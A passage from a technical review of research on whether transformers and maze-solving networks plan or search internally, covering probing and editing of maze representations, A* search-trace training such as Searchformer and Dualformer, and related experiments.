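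The small transformer's attention also fits this account. On stars with three or more arms, it attended mostly to edges on the correct path when it had learned the task, and about equally to all arms when it had not. This is weaker evidence than the interventions on the tree model, because Xu and colleagues didn't edit the attention to see whether the answer changed. Tracing one arm back, like backward chaining in trees, is not search.

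The limit depends heavily on the training. Trainin and colleagues' decoder-only models learned arms of four nodes when they also had to predict the edge list. Saparov and colleagues mixed short and long lookaheads in training and got much further with small transformers that used path merging. Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out its backward steps, and it solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates.

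Xu and colleagues argue that their results support monitoring the written reasoning of language models, since a model that can't plan far ahead internally has to write its plan down. But language models are trained on problems of many different lengths, which is closer to the mixed training that produced deeper lookahead. The experiment shows that a long computation is hard to discover from its final answer alone, though it doesn't set a general limit on how far a language model can plan without writing.

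### When every path comes from the same graph

When all the paths come from one fixed graph, as in Roy and Saparov's experiments, a model can store facts about the graph in its weights instead of working out each route from the prompt. In *ALPINE*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024) studied what a model stores in this case when trained on next-token prediction. Each training example names a start and a goal, then gives a path between them. The model must then produce paths for new pairs.

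A model can solve this task with two tables, one listing the edges and the other recording which nodes can reach which goals. At each step, it picks a neighbour of the current node that can reach the goal. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can hold both tables and produce valid paths almost every time. Such a transformer wouldn't need to look ahead, because the second table already records which neighbours can reach the goal.

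They then analysed how a simplified transformer of this kind learns. If i is the current node and t the goal, it chooses node k as the next node with a probability proportional to

exp(M(i, k) + V(t, k)).

M learns the edges that occur in the training paths. V learns only which nodes have appeared after the start node on a training path to t. If k has never appeared there, training keeps lowering V(t, k), even if the graph contains a route from k to t.

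For example, suppose the training data consist of three paths:

- A, B, C
- A, X, Y
- P, Q, C, E

A new problem asks for a path from A to E. The answer is A, B, C, E, which joins part of the first path to part of the third. At A, the model has to choose between B and X. Neither appeared on a path to E in training, so V does not favor B over X. The model has learned that B leads to C and that C leads to E, but it has not learned to combine these facts.

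Experiments with trained transformers agreed with the analysis. Accuracy was generally high but dropped substantially when the start and goal could be connected only by joining segments of different training paths. Wang and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of current transformers. However, they also prove that a transformer can hold the full reachability table, which suggests that the problem lies in training. Their analysis of learning covers only a one-layer model that always attends to the goal.

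Two members of the same team later co-wrote *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* with Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025). According to Huang and colleagues, the paper gives a largely qualitative analysis of a version of multi-token prediction in which all the predictions share one output head.

A shared head could help the model join segments. Suppose the model predicts the node after next by passing its prediction for the next node through a learned table of edges. On the path P, Q, C, E, it must predict at P that C comes two steps later. Giving more weight to any node that leads to C, including both Q and B, improves this prediction. Training would therefore raise V(E, B), although no training path to E contains B. The next-token part of the training would still lower it, but B would gain an advantage over X, which doesn't lead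 to C.

In this simplified picture, predicting one extra token adds only nodes one edge away from those already seen on paths to the goal. Joining longer segments would require predicting further ahead. The argument also depends on the shared head, because separate heads like those of Huang and colleagues could learn the two predictions independently.

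## Maze networks that hold a map or a goal signal

A network that reads a new maze in every prompt needs an internal map of which cells connect before it can find a route. Researchers have found such maps in several maze-solving transformers, and have changed the routes the transformers write by editing the maps. They have also redirected a maze-running agent by editing an internal marker for its goal. But a map gives only the possible moves and a goal marker only the destination, so a network with both correct may still find its route by search or by a simple rule, and may do so badly.

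### A whole maze in one token's activations

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes written as text. Each prompt lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then gives the start and the goal, and the model writes the path one cell at a time. They focused on two models. The larger, jirpy, has 9.6 million parameters and learned from mazes with forks. The smaller, hallway, has 1.2 million and learned from mazes in which no cell has more than two connections, so after the first step it only had to follow a corridor.

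The test for a map used the activations R of a single token, the last one before the model writes its path. For every cell and each of the four directions, a linear probe p was trained to predict a wall if R · p > 0.5. In jirpy, the probes recovered the layout with over 90% accuracy. This figure slightly overstates their success, because the outer walls are always there and account for a sixth of the probes on a 6-by-6 grid. The map was clearest at the second of twelve layers.

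The map contains only connections already given in the prompt, but the model learned to gather them in one place, in a form that later layers can use. The tree model of Brinkmann and colleagues also gathered edges first, then climbed the tree from the goal. Nobody has found that climbing step in jirpy.

The paths show that a good map does not guarantee a good route. The table gives results on mazes with forks.

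| Model and maze size | Exactly the right path | No wall crossed | Ended at the goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| jirpy, 6 by 6 | 82.4% | 84.0% | 99.2% |
| jirpy, 7 by 7 | 29.3% | 29.7% | 98.4% |
| hallway, 6 by 6 | 24.2% | 37.5% | 94.5% |
| hallway, 7 by 7 | 36.7% | 41.4% | 76.6% |

On 7-by-7 mazes, which are larger than those it trained on, jirpy nearly always reached the goal, but its path went through a wall in about 70% of cases. Its map of these mazes may be wrong, or the map may be right and the later layers may not use it. Checking whether the probes also miss the wall that the path crosses would show which explanation is right.

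A model can also follow a path without a map of the whole maze. In the hallway model, one attention head in the last layer attends mostly to cells next to the current one, but not to those behind a wall. Ivanitskiy and colleagues call this an *adjacency head*. It finds the possible next moves, which is enough to follow a corridor. The hallway model had no clearly decodable map, and some other models also solved mazes well without one, although the very best models had one. In the jirpy model, the map improved at the same points in training as accuracy. Ivanitskiy and colleagues treat this as suggestive but incomplete evidence that the model uses the map. They did not edit the map or remove the adjacency head.

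### Adding and removing connections

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) edited the map inside two models, Stan and Terry. Each model has six layers and about 19 million parameters. They solved 96.6% and 94.3%, respectively, of loop-free mazes on grids of up to 7 by 7. The models differ mainly in how they encode a token's position in the prompt. Stan learned a separate vector for every position, while Terry uses rotary encoding, which depends on the distance between tokens.

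Each connection in the prompt ends with a semicolon. In the first layer of both models, Terry and Stan, several attention heads copy the two connected cells to that semicolon. Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the activations after this layer, then used decision trees to find which features indicate a given connection. Terry has one feature per connection, while Stan has one per connection plus a general feature that is active for all of them. In a model like Stan, changing the activations along one probe's direction would also disturb the general feature, which may explain why earlier attempts to edit such maps with probes failed.

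The researchers added a connection by setting its feature at every semicolon to the highest value they had observed, and removed one by setting its feature to zero. They tried each edit on 200 mazes. They considered only mazes the model had solved before the edit, and counted a success if it then gave the right path for the edited maze.

Adding a connection worked in 35% of cases for Stan, and removing one never did. The failed removals don't show whether Stan uses these features, because the removal test starts from a maze with an additional connection, and Stan cannot handle prompts with more connections than it saw in training, even without an edit. The successful additions show that the longer text causes this problem, since Stan could often use an extra connection that did not lengthen the prompt.

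The evidence that adding works better than removing therefore comes from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that transformers rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. However, an addition is a larger edit than a removal. A loop-free maze that fills a 5-by-5 grid has 24 connections, so an addition writes the new feature in 24 places, whereas a removal turns a feature off in the one place where it was active. The removed connection also remains in the text, where a later layer could read it again.

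These edits are much better evidence than probes that the model uses its map, but they do not show how it chooses a path. If a loop-free maze connects all its cells, adding a connection creates a loop, so the old route stays open when the model switches to a new one. The model might have compared the lengths of the two routes, or it might have worked back from the goal along every branch at once and taken the first branch to reach the start, which would be the shorter one. Neither study traced the later layers, where the difference would show.

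### An agent that goes to the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies an agent that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues had trained the agent's network, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. The network has no memory, so it chooses each move using only the current image of the whole maze. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge, the agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time.

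Three distances predicted which path the agent would take at the fork with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which an agent that planned its route would not need once it knew the number of steps. This is only weak evidence that the agent does not plan, because the accuracy was still 81.7% without that distance, and the straight-line distance and the number of steps rise and fall together in most mazes.

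About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them are active where the cheese is. To test these 11 channels, they replaced the channels' activations with those from another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

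They then set one activation in one channel to a high value, out of 32,768 at that stage, and the agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn and calculated

P = (π_1 · π_2 · … · π_t)^{1/t},

where π_i is the probability of the correct move at step i on the direct path of t steps. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. These numbers are easy to misread, because P is a typical probability per step. An agent with P = 0.695 would follow a ten-step path without a single deviation only about 3% of the time.

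The edits worked less well for squares far from the route to the top-right corner, and placing real cheese on a square attracted the agent more strongly than any of the edits did. The network must therefore have other ways of tracking the cheese.

Moving this signal moves the agent's destination, which is good evidence that it represents a goal. The signal contains no route, so it isn't evidence of search. Mini and colleagues showed this with a further edit. They recorded how the activations changed when they put cheese in a maze, and subtracting that change made the agent ignore the cheese. A plan would have depended on the walls, but the same subtraction worked in a maze with different walls, as long as the cheese was within about two squares of its original position.

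Some later part of the network has to combine the signal with the walls to produce a move. It could do so by search, by dead-end filling or by a learned rule for turning at junctions, and the edit would affect all three. The mazes also have no loops, so each square has only one direct route to it and the agent never has to compare routes to the same square. It must choose between the cheese and the corner, but it could do that by following the stronger of two signals, without planning a route to either.

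*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examined the last convolutional layer of the same network. Many channels there indicate a direction to move in, and when the cheese is outside the training area, they often indicate the way to the top right instead. These channels are close to the output and give the next move, so they don't explain how the network chose it. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* found no channels specialised for individual goals in an agent with several goals, although adding a constant to a whole channel could still redirect the agent.

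By contrast, researchers know much more about how the Sokoban agent builds its routes, but they don't know whether moving its target markers would redirect those routes.

### Predicting hidden parts of the path

Other researchers have tried to improve the route-finding itself by changing what the model has to predict. Nolte, Kitouni and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Navigate Mazes With Multi-Step Prediction*, used a training method called MLM-U. For each maze, it picks a share between 0 and 1 at random, hides that share of the path's tokens, and trains the model to predict all of them from the rest. It minimises

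L = −E[log P(hidden tokens | visible tokens)],

where E is the average over examples and random choices of what to hide. The model often has to predict a cell without seeing the one before it, so it can't always continue from the previous step, as next-token models did on star graphs. In testing, it writes the path from start to goal like an ordinary language model.

The table shows the share of new mazes for which the whole path matched the reference. All the models trained on 100,000 mazes.

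| Mazes | Training | Parameters | 10 by 10 | 20 by 20 | 30 by 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One route, no loops | next-token | 8 million | 45.2% | 20.6% | 18.8% |
| One route, no loops | MLM-U | 8 million | 100% | 100% | 93.8% |
| Scattered walls, many routes | next-token | 15 million | 93.6% | 39.0% | 13.3% |
| Scattered walls, many routes | next-token | 175 million | 94.9% | 53.5% | 19.3% |
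| Scattered walls, many routes | MLM-U | 8 million | 98.5% | 95.2% | 85.5% |

On the mazes with many routes, MLM-U also beat a 175-million-parameter model that had learned from written A* steps as well and scored 70.2% on the largest mazes. Nolte and colleagues took the next-token scores for these mazes from earlier work by Lehnert and colleagues, so differences in training may account for part of the gap. They trained both kinds of model themselves on the loop-free mazes, where the gap is just as striking. There, the MLM-U model was an encoder-decoder and the next-token model was decoder-only, but next-token training did even worse with an encoder-decoder.

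The results give little evidence of what the model computes. Dead-end filling or backward chaining would solve every loop-free maze. The other mazes are harder because the model has to find a shortest route among many, and pattern-matching on a few cells near the start is unlikely to give 85.5%. But computing distances from the goal would be enough, as on Maze-Hard. Nolte and colleagues did not use probes or interventions to examine the model.

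Some of the gain may not come from better planning. On 10-by-10 mazes, the next-token model fitted its training data faster than the MLM-U model but stalled below 50% accuracy on new mazes. MLM-U training hides a different part of the path each time, which turns one maze into many exercises and makes memorising harder. Storing position encodings with 16 bits instead of 32 also cut accuracy on loop-free 30-by-30 mazes from 93.8% to 40%. In a smaller test on very large mazes, the low-precision model followed roughly the right route but skipped some cells and repeated others, so a low score can come from trouble writing the path down. On the mazes with many routes, some of the MLM-U model's answers that were marked wrong were also shortest paths.

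### Confident mistakes in long corridors

Nolte and colleagues suggest that a model trained this way might do better if it filled in the cells it was most certain of first, instead of writing from left to right. Masked diffusion models usually fill in their output in this order, which let them start from the easy end on star graphs. *The Confidence Shortcut* (Kim and No, 2026) shows how this approach can fail.

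A small three-layer model was trained on 10,000 loop-free mazes of 10 by 10 rooms. The model labels each open cell as on or off the route, one cell at a time, starting with its most confident prediction. In a long corridor, the nearby cells look the same whether the corridor is part of the route or leads to a dead end. The model may still label a cell there with high confidence, because guessing from the surrounding cells was usually right in training.

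For comparison, Kim and No made the same models fill in the cells in the order that dead-end filling would, and then fill in the remaining route. They also tested two training methods designed to match confidence-based filling. PAPL gives more weight to tokens the model already predicts well, and PUMA trains on partial answers selected using the model's own confidence. The table shows the share of mazes solved completely, averaged over three runs, for each minimum length of the route's longest corridor.

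| Training | Order of filling | At least 30 cells | At least 50 cells | At least 60 cells |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random masking | confidence | 98.8% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Random masking | dead-end filling | 95.0% | 100% | 100% |
| PAPL | confidence | 89.8% | 69.0% | 56.0% |
| PAPL | dead-end filling | 99.3% | 99.0% | 100% |
| PUMA | confidence | 87.0% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| PUMA | dead-end filling | 93.4% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

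With random masking, the shortcut did limited damage, and below 50 cells ordering by confidence worked slightly better. The damage was much worse with the two other methods, PAPL and PUMA, presumably because they reinforced predictions that were already confident. In the failures that Kim and No analysed, PAPL and PUMA nearly always left out a stretch of the true route, while random masking more often added a false branch. The wrong cells usually formed one continuous piece. Checking cells one at a time afterwards hardly helped, because the wrong labels on either side of a cell supported its own wrong label.

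Kim and No give the models too much credit on mazes when they conclude that the models already had the reasoning abilities they needed and that the order of filling failed to bring them out. An outside program worked out the successful order, and to do so it had to remove every dead end, which solves the maze. The model then only had to label cells whose neighbours already determined the answer. Its success shows that it had learned the local step of dead-end filling, but the program decided where to apply that step next.

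## Transformers trained to write out A* search

A transformer that writes out its search before answering doesn't need an outside program to choose its next step. In _Beyond A\*_, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to do this using _search traces_, which are token-by-token records of the steps A\* took on each problem.

A model that writes a trace carries out the search in its text, one small step of the algorithm at a time, so it doesn't have to do the whole search in its hidden states. A correct trace is good evidence that the model can search in writing, but it doesn't show whether the model also searches in its hidden states.

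### An A* run as text

The maze below has four open cells. S is the start, G is the goal and each # is a wall.

```
S  A  G
X  #  #
```

Each cell has two coordinates, its column and its row, counted from zero at the top left. In the format that Lehnert and colleagues used, an A* run on this maze looks like this:

```
PROMPT   start 0 0   goal 2 0   wall 1 1   wall 2 1

TRACE    create 0 0 c0 c2
         close  0 0 c0 c2
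         create 1 0 c1 c1
         create 0 1 c1 c3
         close  1 0 c1 c1
         create 2 0 c2 c0
         close  2 0 c2 c0

PLAN     plan 0 0
         plan 1 0
         plan 2 0
```

A "create" line means that A* has found a cell and added it to the list of cells to explore. A "close" line means that A* has taken the cell off that list and explored it. The two costs are the number of steps from the start to the cell and the estimated number from the cell to the goal. They add up to two for A and four for X, so A* reaches G without exploring X.

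To continue a trace, the model has to look up a cell's open neighbours, add one to a cost, estimate a distance, or find the lowest total among the cells queued for expansion. The text contains all the information needed for these steps.

Writing the plan can be harder, because the trace leaves out A*'s record of which cell led to which. If the search has explored several branches, the model must work out which of them reached the goal before it can write the first steps of the plan. The network has to solve this small path-finding problem in its hidden states, and Lehnert and colleagues didn't study how it does so.

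### Training with and without traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained models from scratch on mazes with walls on 30% to 50% of the cells. Some models learned to write the trace and then the plan, while *solution-only* models learned to write just the plan.

In one experiment, A* broke ties by a fixed rule, so each maze had only one correct text. The trace models reproduced this text without any wrong tokens for more than 90% of the test mazes, although it was often thousands of tokens long. Most trace models beat the solution-only models, which did especially badly when trained on 100,000 mazes or fewer. The test was harder for the solution-only models in one respect, because they had to predict, without a search trace, which of several shortest routes the tie-breaking rule would pick.

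Another experiment removed this disadvantage. A* broke ties at random, and a model succeeded on a maze if at least one of its 64 attempts produced an optimal plan. The smallest model trained on search traces, with 15 million parameters, still did better than models of up to 175 million parameters trained only on solutions, particularly when there was little training data.

Overall, the trace models needed about a tenth as many training sequences as larger solution-only models. But their sequences were 10 to 100 times longer, so they learned from at least as much text and possibly ten times as much. Traces didn't reduce computation either, because all the maze models trained for 400,000 updates of 16 sequences each. With 100,000 training mazes, a model saw every maze 64 times, and a trace model had many more tokens to process each time.

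Models trained on traces need fewer examples, probably because they can learn a small step from each line of a trace, while a plan shows only the result of all the steps. Other training methods, such as MLM-U, can also make up for the steps a plan leaves out.

### Bootstrapping shorter traces

Lehnert and colleagues then tried to shorten the traces, using Sokoban levels on a 7-by-7 grid with two boxes. Such a level has at most about 49,000 arrangements of the boxes and the agent, far fewer than a four-box level. The dataset also excluded levels whose text exceeded 10,000 tokens, some of which ran to almost 100,000, so it lacked the levels that required the longest searches.

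The method, *search dynamics bootstrapping*, works as follows:

1. Train a model on traces from a version of A* that breaks ties at random, so that the model learns to write different traces for the same level.
2. Have the model write 32 traces and plans for each training level.
3. Take the shortest one that ends in an optimal plan. If it is shorter than the trace in the training set, put it in that trace's place.
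4. Fine-tune the model on the new set for 10,000 steps, then go back to step 2.

Lehnert and colleagues ran three rounds and called the resulting model Searchformer. The table shows how many of 200 test levels each model solved optimally in at least one of 64 attempts. The last column divides the length of A*'s trace by the length of the model's shortest trace, so a number above one means the model wrote less than A*.

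| Training | Parameters | Solved optimally | A* length relative to model's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solution only | 45 million | 86.8% | no trace |
| Solution only | 175 million | 90.0% | no trace |
| Solution only | about 750 million | 92.2% | no trace |
| Traces | 45 million | 90.8% | 0.92 |
| Traces | 175 million | 93.2% | 0.93 |
| Traces, one round of bootstrapping | 45 million | 93.5% | 1.06 |
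| Traces, two rounds | 45 million | 93.4% | 1.18 |
| Traces, three rounds | 45 million | 93.7% | 1.34 |

With only 200 levels, one percentage point is two levels, which is about the margin of error, so the last few models are practically equal in accuracy. Bootstrapping made the small model about as accurate as much larger ones, though some of its gain may come simply from the extra training. The traces, however, kept getting shorter in every round. After three rounds they were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*, which Lehnert and colleagues describe as 26.8% fewer search steps.

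### What "fewer steps" means

The 26.8% figure is based on token counts and covers only attempts that ended in an optimal plan. In less than 5% of attempts, Searchformer found a correct but suboptimal plan, and its traces were then longer than those of A*.

A shorter trace could mean that the model had learned to search better. A* with this heuristic has to close every position it can reach whose costs add up to less than the length of the shortest solution, and it can choose only among ties. Some random runs happen to break ties in ways that shorten the search, and by training on the shortest runs the model could learn which choices tend to do this. It could also learn a better estimate of the remaining distance than the one A* uses, which ignores walls and lets two boxes share a target. Either would let the model explore fewer positions.

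The other possibility is that the model explores in much the same way but writes less of it down. In the four-cell maze, leaving out the line that creates X would shorten the trace from 35 tokens to 30. The plan would still be right, and the cells would close in the same order. Bootstrapping rewards this omission as much as a real improvement because it checks only the trace's length and the final plan.

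Some of the same researchers later wrote in the Dualformer paper, discussed below, that Searchformer's shorter traces were "sketching the search process". This suggests that the traces are shorter at least partly because they leave out steps, but the researchers didn't measure how much of the reduction this explains.

Checking the traces could answer this question. Whenever A* closes a position, it must create every new position that is one move away. If some of these are missing from Searchformer's traces, the model is skipping entries. It has found a better search order if they are all there but it closes fewer positions. If positions are missing, the network might still consider them in its hidden states, or it might not need them. Experiments with deliberately corrupted traces provide more direct evidence on this.

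### Leaving out parts of the trace on purpose

In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) randomly varied how much of each trace to keep, drawing again every time the training example came up. The table applies their scheme to the trace of the four-cell maze, using their probabilities for mazes.

| What the program removed | Probability | Tokens left of 35 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 45% | 35 |
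| All "close" lines | 16.7% | 20 |
| All "close" lines and all costs | 16.7% | 12 |
| The same, and 30% of the "create" lines | 16.7% | about 8 |
| The whole trace | 5% | 0 |

The first word of the resulting model's answer determines whether it writes a trace before the plan. In what Su and colleagues call *slow mode*, the user supplies "create" as the first word, and the model writes a trace and then a plan. In *fast mode*, the user supplies "plan", and the model writes the plan immediately. In *auto mode*, the model picks the first word itself.

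Su and colleagues tested a model with 15 million parameters on 1,000 new 30-by-30 mazes. They again counted a maze as solved if at least one of 64 attempts gave an optimal plan.

| Mode | Dualformer | Comparison model | Reduction in trace length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 97.6% | 93.3% (complete traces) | 45.5% |
| Auto | 96.6% | 93.3% (complete traces) | 59.9% |
| Fast | 80% | 30% (solution only) | no trace |

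The paper's abstract compares slow mode with Searchformer, meaning the version without bootstrapping. Slow mode's traces are shorter because the training examples taught the model to leave out lines and costs, so they are not evidence of a more efficient search. They do show that the model can work without much of what A* records. It did slightly better than the model trained on complete traces, perhaps because the random omissions made memorising harder.

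In fast mode, the model must choose the first step without writing out any search. The rise from 30% to 80% means that training on written traces made the model much better at computing routes in its hidden states. Allowing 64 attempts raises both models' scores, but a stricter score that averages over all attempts was still above 0.9 in fast mode, where 1 would mean that every attempt was optimal.

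The fast-mode result doesn't show that the network searches internally. Writing traces may just teach it which cells connect, much as predicting the edge list seemed to help on star graphs. It could then compute distances from the goal, or head towards the goal with small detours around walls. Probing the network for cells that A* would explore but that aren't on the final route would help show whether it runs the search internally.

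### Traces that contain mistakes

A* traces show an orderly search that always finds the best solution. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on messier traces, many of which never reached a solution. They used a version of the game Countdown in which the goal is to reach a target number by doing arithmetic on four given numbers. For example, the model can make 18 from 74, 24, 36 and 44 by calculating 74 − 44 = 30, 36 − 24 = 12 and 30 − 12 = 18.

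A program produced traces for 500,000 problems using 12 search strategies, all variants of breadth-first and depth-first search with simple heuristics. Each trace lists the numbers currently available, the operations tried and the moves back to earlier positions. In one of the paper's examples, the program tries 24 other operations before it returns to 30 and 12 and subtracts them. Only 57% of the traces end in a solution.

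A* traces include the numbers that determine which cell comes next, so the model only has to compare them. Countdown traces leave out the heuristic's scores, so the model has to work out in its hidden states which option looks most promising, and it writes down only its choice.

A model with 250 million parameters solved 51.3% of new problems after training on these traces. The same model trained on optimal solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 25.7%. The "25%" improvement in the paper's abstract is a gain of about 25 percentage points, which doubles the accuracy.

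Much of this gain probably comes from having more tries. A trace counted as correct if it contained the solution anywhere, so the model trained on search traces could test many combinations. The model trained on optimal solutions had only one attempt. Four numbers allow at most 1,152 sequences of operations, so trying a few dozen covers a noticeable share. A fairer comparison would give the optimal-solution model enough attempts to write the same amount of text. Even so, the result shows that the search-trained model can recover from a wrong step, which a model trained only on perfect solutions has no chance to learn.

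The positions the model visited overlapped most with those of a depth-first search, but the overlap score was only 0.57 out of 1, so the model did not just copy one of the 12 strategies. It may have mixed them or switched between them.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts in two ways. In *STaR*, the model generates many traces and is trained on those that reach the target. This resembles bootstrapping, but without choosing the shortest traces. Three rounds raised accuracy by about five percentage points. *APA*, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards correct and short traces, raised it by about six. The improved models also made fewer arithmetic errors and visited fewer positions before finding a solution.

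They also solved about 36% of a sample of training problems that the program had failed to solve. This is weak evidence that they discovered new methods, because the program had tried only one of the 12 strategies on each problem, and another might have succeeded. The improved models solved about 4% of the problems that none of the 12 strategies could solve. These solutions are better evidence that the models went beyond their examples, though a model that explores at random would also find some solutions that fixed strategies miss.

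### Learning to backtrack from reward alone

All these models began by copying a search program. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a simplified transformer can learn depth-first search without any examples. The agent explores a tree that it can't see. Every node either has k children or is a leaf, and one leaf is the goal. At each step, the agent observes which node it is on and whether that node is a wrong leaf, the goal or neither. It then moves to a child or back to the parent, and earns a reward only for reaching the goal.

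The network has two attention heads. One looks up what the agent did on earlier visits to the current node and lowers the scores of the children it has already tried. The other raises the score for going back at a wrong leaf and lowers it at a node with children. If the agent has tried m of the k children, and q and p are positive numbers set by the weights, the scores are approximately

untried child: q/k

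tried child: q/k − p/m

going back: −q

With k = 3, q = 3 and p = 30, an untried child always scores 1 and going back scores −3, so the agent keeps trying new children. Once it has tried all three, each scores 1 − 10 = −9, and going back has the highest score because it still scores −3.

Yang and colleagues proved that training can produce these weights in two stages. On trees with a single level below the root, the agent learns to leave wrong leaves and not to repeat itself. The goal is always one of the root's children, so the agent never has to back out of a node that has children of its own. On deeper trees, it therefore gets stuck in the first group of leaves it reaches, and its success rate falls by a factor of k, the number of children per node, with each additional level. Training on trees with two levels also teaches it to back out of exhausted nodes, which is enough for trees of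 any depth up to a chosen limit. In a simulation with three children per node, an agent trained on trees with one and two levels also succeeded on trees with four.

In this environment, an episode ends in failure if the agent repeats an action at the same node, so it can enter each branch only once. An agent that leaves a branch before exploring all of it can never return, so depth-first search is the only method that always finds the goal. The proof shows that a reward at the end of the episode is enough to teach a network to remember failed branches and leave them. But it assumes that each head can look up only one type of information, which removes much of what a real network would have to learn.

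The order of exploration can also depend on experience. If some branches contain the goal more often and later rewards count for less, the best policy is to try the most likely branches first. Agents trained in simulations also learned this policy. Such an agent ranks its options, but it still learns what a branch contains only by entering it, so the search takes place in its actions rather than its hidden states.

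### Keeping the search in an outside memory

A written trace grows with every step, and the model has to find the relevant lines in all of it. Futuhi and Sturtevant (2026), in *Planning with Transformers*, avoid this by running a small transformer in a loop and giving it one instruction at a time from an outside memory. The model carries out each instruction and writes new ones into the memory. In one version, the memory is a stack, from which the model can take only the item added last. This suits depth-first search, since the last branch found is the next one to explore. With this design, the model ran depth-first search in loop-free mazes of up to 31 by 31.

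The stack makes the task considerably easier by storing the unfinished branches and returning them in the right order, so the model only has to learn what to do at one cell. No outside program solves the maze, though, because the order comes from the model's own instructions and a simple rule for retrieving them.

Futuhi and Sturtevant also offer a mathematical argument for short inputs. Let ε be the chance of an error in one step and c the greatest chance of recovering from an earlier error. They prove that after very many steps, the chance that the computation has gone wrong is at least

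ε / (c + ε).

The error rate ε stays constant with the outside memory, but when the model works from a growing text, irrelevant tokens push ε toward the error rate of random guessing as the length goes to infinity. The trace models of Lehnert and colleagues wrote thousands of tokens without a mistake, so the problem may appear only in much longer searches. The formula also gives only a lower bound on the chance of failure, so it can't guarantee that the outside memory works well.

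### Five strategies in one network

The studies of Searchformer, Dualformer and Stream of Search judged models by the text they produced. Yang and colleagues looked inside their network, but it was very simple. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (Rahmani, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) intervened in the hidden computation of a trained 360-million-parameter model. An ordinary transformer runs its layers in a fixed order, but in this model a small component called a router chooses each layer from a shared collection, 16 times in a row for each stretch of text.

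The model learned to solve loop-free 8-by-8 mazes by breadth-first search, depth-first search, A*, bidirectional search and dead-end filling. It wrote every solution in the same format, a list of visited cells, so the strategies differed only in the order of the cells. A label in the prompt named the strategy, but only the router received it.

Rahmani and colleagues recorded which layers the router favoured for each strategy. They then replaced the label with a neutral filler and forced the model to use the layers for a chosen strategy. The model wrote that strategy's trace with nearly 100% accuracy.

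This is direct evidence that the choice of layers controls which search the model writes out. But the training almost guaranteed a result like this, because only the router had information about which strategy to use, and it had to pass that information on through its choice of layers. The layers might be building blocks that the model combines into different algorithms, as Rahmani and colleagues suggest. Or a few of them might act as a signal that determines which strategy the others follow. Changing one layer at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

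The experiment also doesn't show whether the model searches before it writes. The model could compute each visited cell from those already listed, or work out the whole route first and then write a trace that fits the requested strategy. Probing the model for the finished route before it writes its first cell would distinguish the two.

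## Transformers trained on wrong or irrelevant search traces

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained on search traces from the wrong mazes solved about as many maze problems as models trained on correct traces, and sometimes many more. Correct plans were also only loosely associated with valid traces. We would expect neither result if the models found routes by carrying out the search they write down, because training on wrong traces should then make their plans worse, and their traces should be valid whenever their plans are correct.

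### Replaying a trace

The researchers used the trace format of Lehnert and colleagues, with its "create" and "close" lines. They generated 500,000 loop-free mazes on a 30-by-30 grid with Wilson's algorithm, which builds a maze out of random walks, and another 500,000 by scattering walls at random. They trained a separate transformer with about 380 million parameters from scratch on each set. They counted a plan as correct if it reached the goal without crossing a wall, even if a shorter route existed.

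A checking program then replayed each trace and kept its own lists of open and closed cells. It rejected a trace if a line was malformed, referred to a wall, created a cell that was not next to the last closed one, or closed a cell that was already closed or had never been created. The trace also had to close the goal, and the resulting route had to match the plan.

In the four-cell maze of the previous section, deleting the line that creates A would make the trace invalid, because a later line closes A. Deleting the line that creates X would leave the trace valid, because a missing neighbour isn't one of the listed errors. Nor is closing a cell that doesn't have the lowest cost. A valid trace is therefore a legitimate search of the maze, but not necessarily an A* search. The check is still very strict in that a single bad line makes the whole trace invalid, and a trace of 3,500 tokens has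 700 lines.

### Right plans with invalid traces, and the reverse

The researchers tested each model on 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators. Kruskal's algorithm and randomised depth-first search also produce mazes without loops, and those from depth-first search have long corridors. The "drunkard's walk" carves out caves with loops. The table breaks down all the answers from the models trained on correct traces, using figures calculated from the published percentages.

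| Training mazes | Test mazes | Right plan, valid trace | Right plan, invalid trace | Wrong plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wilson | Wilson | 78.1% | 1.8% | 20.1% |
| Wilson | Kruskal | 80.9% | 2.3% | 16.8% |
| Wilson | Depth-first | 49.7% | 4.3% | 46.0% |
| Wilson | Drunkard's walk | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wilson | Scattered walls | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Scattered walls | Wilson | 36.3% | 4.5% | 59.2% |
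| Scattered walls | Kruskal | 41.5% | 3.1% | 55.4% |
| Scattered walls | Depth-first | 17.0% | 2.9% | 80.1% |
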